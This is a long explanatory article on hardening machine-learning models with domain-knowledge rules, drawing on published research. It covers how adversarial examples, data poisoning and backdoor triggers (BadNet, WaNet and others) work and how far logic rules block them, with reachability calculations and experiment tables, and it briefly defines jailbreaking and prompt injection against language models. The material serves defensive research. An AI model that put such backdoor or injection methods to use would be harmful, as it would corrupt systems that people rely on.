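# Combining domain knowledge and data to secure AI systems

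## What is combined, and which attacks it is meant to stop

Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. An engineer who trains a model to recognise road signs doesn't write down what a stop sign is, but shows the model thousands of labelled photographs, and training adjusts it until its answers match the labels. These data-driven models can be very accurate and still easy to fool, because someone can change their answers by altering a photograph or tampering with the training examples. One defence is to add domain knowledge, which is what experts in a field know independently of the training data and can state as rules, physical laws, limits on inputs or written policies. An attacker then has to get past the knowledge as well as the model.

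*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that looks for stop signs. A second program has the easier job of detecting octagons, and engineers can build it with traditional computer-vision techniques. The system combines the two outputs using the rule that a stop sign is an octagon. Suppose an attacker gets the classifier to report a stop sign where there is a rectangular speed-limit sign. The second program finds no octagon, so the two outputs contradict the rule, which exposes the error. The classifier is the main model, the one that needs protection. The octagon detector is an auxiliary model, a further detector whose output the system compares with the main model's through a rule.

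A rule is a piece of domain knowledge in a form that a program can check. A hard rule has no exceptions, while a soft rule has a weight, so strong evidence against it can override it. Gürel and colleagues use soft rules, and the example suggests why. A conflict shows that something has gone wrong, but not where. The classifier may be wrong, or mud on the sign may have hidden the octagon from the shape detector. Their system weighs all the outputs together and picks the most probable answer.

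A single rule stops few attacks. The rule that stop signs are octagonal catches false stop signs, but not stickers that make a real stop sign read as a speed limit, because the rule doesn't apply to signs read as speed limits. Blocking that attack takes a second rule, that octagonal signs are stop signs. Neither rule stops an attacker who changes a speed limit of 30 to 80, because the sign keeps its shape and is still read as a speed limit. Engineers can therefore judge a set of rules by how many inputs an attacker could still get classified as a chosen wrong answer without breaking any rule.

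### The attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on a model already in use from attacks on its training.

Once a model is in use, the attacker's main tool is the adversarial example, an input altered to make the model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to see, but researchers have also used visible changes, fooling face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Criminals often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped,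 masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal change.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts training data to make the model worse in general or to produce one particular mistake. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input, and *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as a special type of data poisoning. A sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except those with a small yellow square in one corner. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor, because the test photographs contain no yellow squares. Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor, but someone who controls the training code or the finished model can also do it.

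Language models introduced another kind of attack, malicious instructions in text. These models receive instructions and reading material in the same form, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) distinguishes two routes. In jailbreaking, the user writes a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in a web page, file or tool description that the model reads while working for someone else. Other papers use the terms differently. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) applies "prompt injection" to any malicious prompt in the input and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for prompts that arrive through outside content. The difference in route matters to anyone writing rules, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim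 of an injection. A policy about whose instructions a system may follow can therefore block an injection while doing nothing about a jailbreak.

Prompt injection includes many kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts injections along nine dimensions, including whether the attacker splits the instruction into fragments, whether the injection takes effect only under a certain condition, and whether it disrupts the user's task. A defence may stop some of these classes and miss others, and the paper warns that a blanket claim of resistance would hide this.

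The likelihood of each attack depends on what the attacker can access. For learned intrusion detectors, *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) rates poisoning and backdoors as continuing but less frequent risks, because both require access to the training pipeline. That judgement applies poorly to large language models, because their developers train them on text from the public internet, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the data that attackers can manipulate.

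### What the attacker knows, and how to score a defence

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's architecture and parameters, and perhaps its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Many real cases fall in between. Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the target.

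An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Researchers insist on testing against such attacks because many published defences have failed against them. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each. Knowledge-based defences need the same testing, and they have a particular weakness because the knowledge they use is usually public, such as the fact that stop signs are octagons. An adaptive attacker will try to fool the classifier and the shape detector together, or will aim for a wrong answer that the rules permit.

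Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on attacked inputs. The attack success rate is the share of eligible inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Eligible inputs are commonly those the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy always refers to a particular attack, and a stronger attack will lower it, so high robust accuracy against a weak attack is little evidence that a model is secure.

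Defences often cost some clean accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. To put both on one scale, Gürel and colleagues use a weighted average:

weighted robust accuracy = (share of inputs under attack × robust accuracy) + (share of ordinary inputs × clean accuracy)

In an invented example, one classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and 20% of attacked ones, while a second, which has a rule check, is right on 96% and 70%. If attackers alter one input in ten, the classifier with the check has the higher average accuracy, at 93.4% against 91.1%. If they alter one in a hundred, the unprotected classifier has the higher average, at 98.2% against 95.7%. The choice therefore depends on the attack rate, which the defender does not control and can rarely estimate well. Where a single success is enough for the attacker, as with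 a forged identity check, the average is the wrong measure, and robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked inputs) should count for more.

### Securing AI, and using AI for security

Securing an AI system means protecting the model from attack, while using AI for security means using the model to protect something else, such as a network, a bank account or a computer. Only the first applies to a road-sign classifier, which is not a security tool.

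A malware detector belongs to both, because it protects computers and malware writers have a reason to evade it. Attacks on learned security tools are older than the deep-learning boom. Vassilev and colleagues trace the evasion of spam filters to 2004 and the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Newer designs can be attacked in new ways. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) concerns intrusion detectors that retrieve reference material from a store before classifying activity. An attacker who can write to that store can also corrupt the detector's output, so the defender must protect the added knowledge too.

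Slightly changing a few thousand pixels of a photograph still leaves a picture, but changing a few thousand bytes of a program will probably stop it from running. Vassilev and colleagues report that attack methods from image recognition, applied directly to network traffic or software, produce infeasible inputs, meaning ones that violate the constraints of their field and so could not occur in reality. These constraints are domain knowledge that a defender can use to reject impossible inputs, but a competent attacker can also use them to decide where to search. Pierazzi and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy describes, built adversarial Android malware that satisfied the constraints.

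### Why data alone may fall short

*Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020), a much-discussed argument for adding knowledge, starts with a photograph of the Alps. Inception v3, an image classifier, labelled it correctly with 94.39% confidence. An attack then calculated which direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, changed it slightly, and repeated this ten times, carrying over momentum from one round to the next. The picture looked the same to a human, but the classifier now labelled it "dog" with 99.99% confidence.

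The example comes from the team's own attack research, published in 2018. Newer classifiers have since replaced Inception v3, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still described adversarial examples as widespread across model architectures and fields of application.

Zhang and colleagues look for the cause in learning theory. Training selects, from a large family of functions, the one with the smallest average error on a sample of data. In theory, this function approaches the true one as the sample grows, provided that the data are complete and free of noise. Real data are incomplete and noisy. This part of the argument is rather loose, since incomplete data would explain mistakes in general, while the mistake on the Alps photograph was found by a deliberate search. A small average error on a sample does not guarantee a small error on the worst input an adversary can construct.

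Their other explanation fits the attack better. They argue that deep networks pick up recurring local fragments and fail to learn meaningful parts. They point to one unit in the image network VGG-16 that responded to a patch of a bird's head. Altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses activated the same unit, and the network classified them as birds. A person who knows that a bird has a beak, wings and legs would not consider that patch enough to identify one. The NIST taxonomy mentions a similar hypothesis, that models rely on features with no counterpart in human perception. If that is right, a rule about parts and shapes supplies evidence that the learned features don't provide.

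Based on this diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues divide AI into three generations. The first relied on knowledge, algorithms and computing power. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its makers drew rules from 700,000 master games and tuned about 6,000 parameters with the help of grandmasters, and its hardware examined 200 million positions a second. The second generation replaced knowledge with data. Its main example is AlphaGo, the Go program whose later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from about 100 million games against itself, when people had played perhaps 30 million in the history of the game. The third generation, which did not yet exist, would use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together.

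The paper sketches two ways to build it. In the first, a perceptual layer extracts concepts from images and sound, and a symbolic layer reasons over them. This is close to what other researchers call a neuro-symbolic system, which pairs a neural network for recognising concepts with explicit logic for reasoning. In the second, engineers convert the knowledge into vectors, the lists of numbers on which neural networks operate, and do all the processing on those vectors. Zhang and colleagues recommend pursuing both at once, because neither was certain to work.

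The paper argues that combining knowledge with data will be an important path to robustness, but it reports no experiment in which a combined system is attacked. The two defences described in most detail, a filter that removes adversarial noise and a method for training several networks to disagree in useful ways, contain no knowledge about the objects in the pictures. The paper concedes that new attacks soon defeat most defences of this kind. Its main example of mixing text and images in one vector space, a program that answers textbook questions, did only slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice items.

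Zhang also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the Logogram newsletter, notes that the role gives him some incentive to stress security problems. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, says that RealAI's security platform, developed with technical support from Tsinghua, is based on Zhang's third-generation theory. Zhang had set out the three generations before the 2020 paper, in May 2019, when Tsinghua opened a research centre under Zhu's direction, as Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reported. His commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it makes independent tests more valuable than further statements of the theory.

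### The case against hand-written knowledge

Zhang and colleagues' own paper contains some of the strongest evidence against their position. Deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from about 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. They acknowledge that programs reached such results without domain knowledge, working from raw pixels, sound waves and board positions. They also acknowledge that people still extract most knowledge by hand, which is very inefficient, and they compare building a usable store of common sense to a Manhattan Project.

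Sutton (2019) generalized from this record in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers put their own understanding into a system because it helps in the short run, but as computing power grows, simpler methods that can use it overtake them. Zhang and colleagues treat Deep Blue as a triumph of expert knowledge, but Sutton cites it as a case of massive search defeating researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Deep Blue used both search and expert knowledge, so it is weak evidence for either view.

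Later systems mostly moved towards Sutton's position. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (Myne, Leahy and Soklaski, 2022), a review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that favours built-in knowledge, traces how DeepMind gradually removed such knowledge from its game-playing systems. AlphaGo had learned from human games and the rules of Go. By 2020 its successor MuZero was mastering several games without being told their rules. The review adds that knowledge-based models take much manual work, suit one problem at a time and can carry their makers' biases. It also reports that training without built-in knowledge can take far more computation. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, took 86,000 hours of processor time to train, compared with 64 for a standard image classifier, although CLIP could do far more.

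Sutton's argument is about how well systems perform and doesn't consider adversaries. More data and computation raise average accuracy, but that does not necessarily make a system resistant to inputs chosen by an attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues include large language models among the systems that remain open to attack. Supporters of combining knowledge and data have often claimed that it improves robustness without measuring it. *Combined use of knowledge and data* (2023), from the German academy of engineering, acatech, promises more robust models but acknowledges that knowledge-based systems scale poorly and that the field lacks benchmarks. Myne and colleagues found measured gains in the literature, such as 40% to 96% less training data, but none of the papers they reviewed reported robustness to adversarial attack. Their selection was incomplete, since Gürel and colleagues had published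 attack experiments the year before, but the gap suggests that few researchers had tested the claim by then.

The objection about slow manual work is very strong for expert systems, which need rules for everything they do. A defence can leave recognition to the learned model and use a few rules to catch the mistakes that matter most. The octagon rule, for example, did not take decades of knowledge engineering. But somebody still has to build the octagon detector and keep the rule correct, and many tasks have no short, stable fact to base a rule on. No such fact separates a sincere product review from a paid one.

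### Where the knowledge enters

Engineers can add domain knowledge during training, while the system runs, or when they test it. For training, Myne and colleagues list several methods, such as adding simulated examples that obey known physical laws, building a known structure into the network, and changing the learning procedure so that an answer that breaks a rule counts as an error. The finished model needs no extra components, but it has only learned a tendency to follow the rule, and an adversarial example may still make it break the rule.

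A run-time check compares each answer with the rules before anything acts on it, as in the road-sign case. It works even when the defender cannot retrain the model, but it requires auxiliary detectors or trustworthy measurements, which take time and which an attacker can also target.

In testing, domain knowledge helps engineers generate feasible attacks and recognise failures without a labelled answer, though it does not stop attacks directly. For example, if a classifier reports a stop sign but a measurement shows four corners, the tester knows that one of them is wrong without looking at the photograph.

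## Choosing the knowledge and estimating what it can block

Engineers first have to choose which knowledge to use, wherever it enters the system. Traffic experts, for example, know thousands of facts about roads, but most of those facts would not hinder an attacker. To choose, engineers first state what the attacker wants and can change, then list the facts and signals the attacker cannot change, write them as rules, measure how often each rule fails on clean data, and estimate which attacks the rules exclude.

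### Starting from the attacker

A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, while an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer. Rules can make the targeted attacker's chosen answer impossible, but some other wrong answer will nearly always satisfy the rules, and that is enough for an untargeted attacker.

Engineers also need to write down what the attacker can alter. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) does this precisely. Its attacker supplies training data and can alter some of the images and their labels, but does not run the training or know the model's design. Once the system is in use, the attacker can place a trigger in the image. The attacker cannot alter the rules or the source of the system's second input, called the context.

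A rule is most useful when it ties the attacked input to something the attacker cannot change. The octagon detector from the road-sign example is weak here because it depends on the same sign as the classifier. A stored map of sign locations comes from a different source, so changing it takes a separate attack. For each signal, engineers should ask who could alter it and what access they would need.

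### Writing the facts as rules

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) sorts stop-sign rules into necessary conditions (the sign must be octagonal) and sufficient ones (a red octagon is enough). An ordinary sign classifier outputs only the type of sign, so checking these rules requires a detector for each concept, such as "red" or "octagonal". Building one usually takes labelled images. The team may also not know all the rules when it trains the model, because the specification has gaps or the system later moves to a new setting.

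Dankworth and Schwalbe propose a way to add detectors to a network that is already trained. A network trained to find stop signs has probably learned to represent redness and octagons in its inner layers, so they attach a small linear classifier to one of those layers for each concept and train only the classifiers. This needs few labelled examples and leaves the original network unchanged. Their short position paper has no experiments, and they intend the detectors to find attacks, not block them. One weakness of the design as a defence is that the detector and the main model share inner layers, so a single change to the image can mislead both.

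The best-documented case of rule writing comes from driving. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added rules to 22 videos filmed from a car, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had already drawn a box around every road user and traffic light and chosen from 41 labels to describe what it was, what it was doing and where it was. The team wrote a first set of rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those that held for every box in the collection, which left 243. They considered this effort negligible compared with annotating the videos.

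Of the 243 rules, 214 simply state that two labels cannot occur together. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same collection, prints some of the rules in both logic and words. For example, "not TL, not TurLft" means that at least one of the two labels must be absent, so a traffic light cannot turn left. Longer rules limit an action to the agents that can perform it, such as the rule that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two rules require labels instead of forbidding them. Every box needs at least one agent, and every agent except a traffic light needs a location.

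### Measuring how often the rules fail on clean data

A rule can fail on ordinary data because the rule is wrong, a label is wrong, or a detector made a mistake. Engineers need to know the cause before they change anything.

The ROAD-R team left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians often don't. The rules it kept describe what is possible, not proper behaviour. The team also left out the seemingly indisputable rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some boxes carried both labels by mistake and the team preferred rules that agreed with the data. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, pointed out that the dataset contains vehicles labelled as both incoming and outgoing. They found it odd to train a model on data known to be wrong and then correct the model's output.

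For a defender, correcting the labels is better than dropping the rule, because every true rule that the team drops gives the attacker more answers to aim for. Dropping every rule that has an exception also makes poisoning easier, since an attacker who can plant a few false labels could get a true rule removed. The team should therefore inspect the exceptions by hand before dropping a rule.

A model's output can constantly break a rule that every correct label satisfies. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues ran six video models that were state of the art in 2022 and found that about 90% or more of their predictions broke at least one rule, whatever the confidence threshold, even though nobody had attacked the models. One model detected a red light in one frame and a light that was both red and green in the next. With detectors like these, a broken rule is very weak evidence of an attack, because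 rules are broken all the time in ordinary driving. Engineers therefore need to check a rule on clean data both against verified labels, to test the rule itself, and against the output of the detectors in use, to measure the rate of false alarms. How much those false alarms matter depends on how rare attacks are.

Numerical constraints can fail just as often. A patient's chance of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the chance within five. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues trained separate models to predict the risk at each horizon from one to ten years, using patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Logistic regression and random forests, two older statistical methods, broke the rule at least once for about 20% of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, broke it for over 99%. The rule follows from the definition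 of risk, so every violation was a model error. Random forests had the fewest violations but were the least accurate method, so a team cannot assume that an accurate model follows the rules.

### Which form of knowledge, and how strict

The form of a rule affects what it costs and how sharply it separates possible answers from impossible ones.

| Form | Example | Main cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
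| Logical rule | A traffic light cannot turn left | A detector for every concept in the rule | Exact, if the detectors are right |
| Numerical constraint | Ten-year risk is at least five-year risk | Very little, if the system already outputs the numbers | Exact when it follows from a definition, looser when the limit comes from experience |
| Physical equation | Distance travelled must match speed and time | Sensors, measured parameters and a tolerance for error | As fine as the tolerance |
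| Written policy | An assistant may not send customer records outside the company | Turning ordinary language into checks | Low wherever the wording needs judgement |

Physical equations are exact, but sensors are noisy, so a check has to allow some disagreement between the equation and the measurements, and an attacker can stay within that allowance. A written policy often exists already, so engineers don't have to write one, but it may not cover every case a program has to decide. For example, a program checking the policy in the table has to decide whether a summary of a customer record is itself a customer record, and the policy may not cover that case. Engineers can also extract constraints from data automatically, as some malware and intrusion detectors do, though such a constraint may hold only for the sample it came from.

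A rule should be hard if exceptions are impossible and the signals behind it are reliable. The rule that a light cannot be red and green at once has no exceptions, but the video models of 2022 were not reliable enough to make it a hard rule. Where exceptions occur or detectors make mistakes, a soft rule is safer, because a detector error can make a hard rule reject a correct answer. However, an attacker can manufacture the evidence that overrides a soft rule. In 2022 Myne and colleagues noted that researchers had largely failed to report harm from knowledge that was too restrictive or misleading, so published gains may give too favourable a picture.

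Policies need a different test because they state what a system may do, not what can happen. The rule that pedestrians must use crossings is a poor hard rule for recognising pedestrians, because people break it. But a requirement that the car itself stop at a red light can be a hard rule, even though human drivers sometimes run red lights.

### Counting the facts an attacker must falsify

The number of outputs that rules exclude is a poor guide to security, because an attacker needs only one permitted output that is wrong in a way that helps them. With 41 labels, there are about 2.2 trillion possible label sets for a box, and the ROAD-R rules permit only 4,985,868 of them, or roughly one in 440,000. Yet changing "red traffic light" to "green traffic light" breaks no rule.

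It is more informative to count how many separate facts the attacker would have to falsify. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study classifiers that first recognise attributes and then infer the class from them. A no-entry sign, for example, is red, round and marked with a slash. The distance between two classes is the smallest number of attributes that have to change to turn an example of one into an example of the other. If d is the smallest distance between any two classes, they define a radius:

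r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down

If an attacker falsifies at most r attributes, the altered description is still closer to the true class than to any other, so a system can recover the right answer. It can tolerate one false attribute when d = 3 and two when d = 5. Error-correcting codes use the same arithmetic to repair damaged messages.

Chen and Zhao built a classifier on this principle, giving a class credit for both exact matches and nearby attribute combinations. In one test, the classifier had to add up five handwritten digits, each treated as an attribute, while the attacker altered the image to falsify one of them. At the strongest setting shown, its robust accuracy stayed above 80%, while an earlier version that used the same attributes without credit for near matches fell below 40%. When the attack covered two digits, the radius for this task, the new classifier scored up to 37%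 higher than the best competing model. Its advantage tended to shrink when the attack covered more digits.

These tasks suited the method because Chen and Zhao had restricted which combinations of digits could occur, to keep the classes far apart. If all five-digit combinations could occur, changing one digit would change the sum, so the distance between classes would be 1 and the radius would be 0. In a real application, the two classes an attacker most wants to confuse may well differ in only one attribute, as speed limits of 30 and 80 do.

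The count can also overstate how much work an attacker must do. On a set of traffic signs with a distance of 3, the new classifier's lead over simpler models shrank as the attack grew stronger, even though the attacker targeted only one attribute at a time, because attacking one attribute also damaged the recognition of others. Every diamond-shaped sign in that data was white, so the model had probably learned to judge colour partly by shape, which let one change falsify two facts. Training the attribute detectors on adversarial examples reduced the effect. Engineers who count facts should therefore attack each detector separately and check whether the others stay correct.

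### Reachability

The distance between classes does not take account of information that the attacker cannot touch. Corallo and colleagues define a measure that does. They consider systems in which a neural network turns an image into a concept, and fixed rules combine the concept with a trusted context to give an answer. Suppose an attacker can make the network see any concept it is able to recognise, but has to use the same one every time. The reachability of a target answer is the largest share of inputs on which this attacker could get that answer:

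reachability of t = the maximum, over all concepts z, of the share of trusted contexts c for which the rules derive t from z and c

Their multiplication task shows how this works. The system sees a picture of one handwritten digit, receives a second digit as a trusted number, and must output their product. The attacker controls the picture. Assume the trusted digit is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9.

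If the target is 0, the attacker makes the network read the picture as 0. Zero times any digit is 0, so the attack works with all ten trusted digits. The reachability is therefore 1, and the rules give no protection.

If the target is 24, the attacker could make the network read a 3, 4, 6 or 8. Reading a 4 gives 24 only when the trusted digit is 6, and each of the other choices also works with exactly one trusted digit. The attacker can therefore succeed at most one time in ten, so the reachability is 0.1. The same limit applies to every target except 0, because whichever digit the network reads, at most one trusted digit gives a non-zero target.

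No two digits multiply to 13, so a target of 13 has a reachability of 0. Even an attacker who controls the picture completely can't get that answer.

A defender can do this calculation before training anything, since it needs only the rules and the frequencies of the contexts. Because it covers every possible target, it also shows which ones need another defence.

### The backdoor experiments

Corallo and colleagues tested the idea on DeepProbLog, a well-known neuro-symbolic system. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced it in *DeepProbLog* (2018) as an extension of ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language in which a programmer attaches probabilities to facts. DeepProbLog takes those probabilities from a neural network's output instead, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains. Suppose the network assigns a probability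 of 0.9 to a picture showing a 4 and 0.1 to it showing a 9, and the trusted digit is 6. The program then gives the product 24 a probability of 0.9 and 54 a probability of 0.1. Every other product gets exactly 0, because the network assigns no probability to any other digit.

*Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) describes how the system trains the network. The system converts the logic into a circuit of additions and multiplications, then uses the circuit to calculate how a small change in the network would affect the final answer. The network can therefore learn digits from products alone. If the correct product is 24 and the trusted digit is 6, training makes the network more likely to read the picture as a 4. Such training can also teach a network wrong concepts that happen to give right answers, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

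A false label affects the network through the same mechanism. If the trusted digit is 6 and an attacker labels a picture 0, training teaches the network to read the trigger as a 0. If the attacker labels it 13 instead, no reading of the picture can produce that label, so the example cannot teach the network to answer 13.

The experiments covered four tasks. In the first, the system added a pictured digit to a trusted one, and in the second it multiplied them. In the third, called binding, it identified a pictured item of clothing, using the rule that the item had to suit the same season as a trusted second item and cover a different part of the body. In the fourth, a network recognised 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as obstacles, in driving scenes, and rules converted these concepts into actions. Corallo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with ordinary networks that had the same image-processing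 part, data and training settings, and differed only in how they produced the final answer.

They planted backdoors with four published attacks. BadNet adds a small patch to the picture, WaNet warps it slightly, FTrojan alters its frequency components, and ReFool blends in a reflection. They poisoned 10% of the training examples and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Clean accuracy mostly stayed close to that of unpoisoned models. The table gives the average attack success rates for BadNet.

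| Task and target | Reachability | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.102 | 0.807 | 0.100 |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0.000 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| Addition, 9 | 0.105 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| Binding, bag | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.816 |
| Binding, ankle boot | 0.566 | 0.999 | 0.567 |
| Driving, stop | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| Driving, forward and stop | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

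Attack success rates against DeepProbLog closely follow reachability. In the driving task, the rules cannot derive "forward" and "stop" together, and the success rate for that contradictory command fell from 0.997 to 0. The rules made no difference for "stop", which is a legitimate command. Stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous, so in practice the attacker would lose little by giving up the contradictory command. The attacker could also make the car take no action in 99% of cases. That output never occurs in the original driving data, so adding a rule that requires at least one action would have passed the test on clean data and made this target unreachable.

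Two of the BadNet figures for binding slightly exceed the supposed maximum, probably because the measure counts only inputs that the poisoned model got right before the trigger was added, and this set differs a little between models. The FTrojan results need more caution. In the arithmetic tasks, the attack failed even against ordinary networks, so its results there can't show whether the rules help. Corallo and colleagues still include it in their averages, which lowers the average attack success rate against DeepProbLog for target 0 in multiplication to 76.6%, although the other three attacks succeeded in 91% to almost 100% of cases.

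A targeted success rate of 0 also doesn't mean that the system answered correctly. The rate counts only cases in which the system gave the attacker's exact target, so an image with the trigger could still lead to a different wrong action.

The untargeted tests, in which any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, show how often this can happen. For the arithmetic examples, the attacker labelled each poisoned example with the true answer plus one. On the addition task, the three working attacks succeeded against DeepProbLog in 83% to 93% of cases. On the binding task, they succeeded in 74% to 78%, compared with 98% or more for ordinary networks. On the driving task, DeepProbLog and the ordinary networks were about equally vulnerable.

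Addition does so little to block the attack because the false labels are consistent with the rules. If the network classifies every triggered digit as one higher, the sum also rises by one. Corallo and colleagues' prediction tables show this shift.

Multiplication was the exception, where the success rate against DeepProbLog was 52% for BadNet, 13% for ReFool and under 1% for WaNet. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers rather than to any inherent strength of the system. The false labels also fit the rules badly, since adding one to a product rarely gives another multiple of the trusted digit. An attacker who knew the rules could label each example as if the pictured digit were one higher, which would probably work much better. The experiments did not include this adaptive attack.

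The rules did not stop the network from learning the trigger. When Corallo and colleagues examined its internal representations, images with the trigger formed a separate group even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, earlier than in the ordinary network. The rules only prevented that learned response from producing impossible answers. If engineers reused the network with looser rules, the backdoor could start working.

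### What the estimate assumes

Reachability limits only an attacker who always induces the same concept. For target 24, the attack succeeded in 14%, 33%, 37% and 14% of cases when the trusted digit was 3, 4, 6 and 8 respectively, and it failed with all other trusted digits. The trigger had evidently led to different digits in different cases, but each of these could produce 24 with only one trusted digit, so the overall success rate stayed near one in ten.

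An attacker who can see the trusted digit and has several triggers could succeed much more often by choosing the trigger that fits. For target 24 in multiplication, the limit would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, because four of the ten trusted digits have a partner that makes 24. For target 9 in addition, it would rise from 0.1 to 1, because every trusted digit has a partner that makes 9. For target 13 in multiplication, it would stay at 0. These higher limits also apply to ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker can compute a new change for every image. To calculate them, a defender counts the contexts for which at least one concept gives the target.

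The defender also needs to know how often each context occurs. Corallo and colleagues calculated a second version of the measure for an attacker who lacks this information and assumes that all contexts are equally common. For T-shirts in the binding task, this version gives 0.4, while the real frequencies give 0.605. BadNet reached 0.588, so a defender who assumed equal frequencies would have underestimated the danger.

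Most of the protection depends on the context being trustworthy, and the experiments never tested what happens when it isn't. If the attacker could alter both digits in the multiplication task, one trigger could produce a 4 and another a 6, and target 24 would be reachable every time. Only products that no two digits can give, such as 13, would remain blocked. The driving task resembles this case because all 21 concepts come from the same image and there is no independent context, so reachability can only be 0 or 1. Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted context to such systems, which would bring the reachability of more targets below 1.

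They also did not test tasks in which the attacker alters several images at once, or an attacker who can poison the labels of the intermediate concepts. Their attacker could falsify only final answers. An attacker who could also label a picture of a 7 as a 4 could teach the network false concepts directly, and the resulting answers would not violate the rules.

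## Building rules into training

DeepProbLog uses the rules every time it gives an answer. A simpler method leaves the network's design alone and uses the rules only in training. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. Engineers add a penalty that grows as the answers break the rules:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × rule penalty

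The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a broken rule counts compared with a wrong label. At zero, training ignores the rules.

### Turning a rule into a number

A rule is either true or false, but a network outputs probabilities. Training also requires calculating how a small change in each output would change the penalty, so the penalty can't just be a count of broken rules.

Take the rule that a stop sign is an octagon, and suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "stop sign" and 0.2 to "octagon". The rule fails only if the sign is a stop sign and is not an octagon. If the two outputs are treated as independent, the probability of a violation is:

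0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, use this product as the penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, instead take the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, which they call the semantic loss:

−ln(1 − 0.72) = −ln 0.28 = 1.27

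If the octagon output rises to 0.9, the probability of a violation falls to 0.09 and the semantic loss to 0.094.

The product can never exceed 1, while the semantic loss grows without limit as a violation becomes certain, so it penalizes confident violations much more heavily. The semantic loss also has the same value for all equivalent forms of a rule. Xu and colleagues point out that this isn't always true of penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth. However, the semantic loss can be hard to compute, because complicated rules need special reasoning software.

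Training can reduce either penalty by raising the octagon output or lowering the stop-sign output. A network that never reported a stop sign would therefore satisfy the rule on every image. Labels prevent this where they exist. For images without labels, Melacci and colleagues recommend giving more weight to rules that require the network to report something. In their experiments, they gave the rule about choosing a main class ten times the weight of the others.

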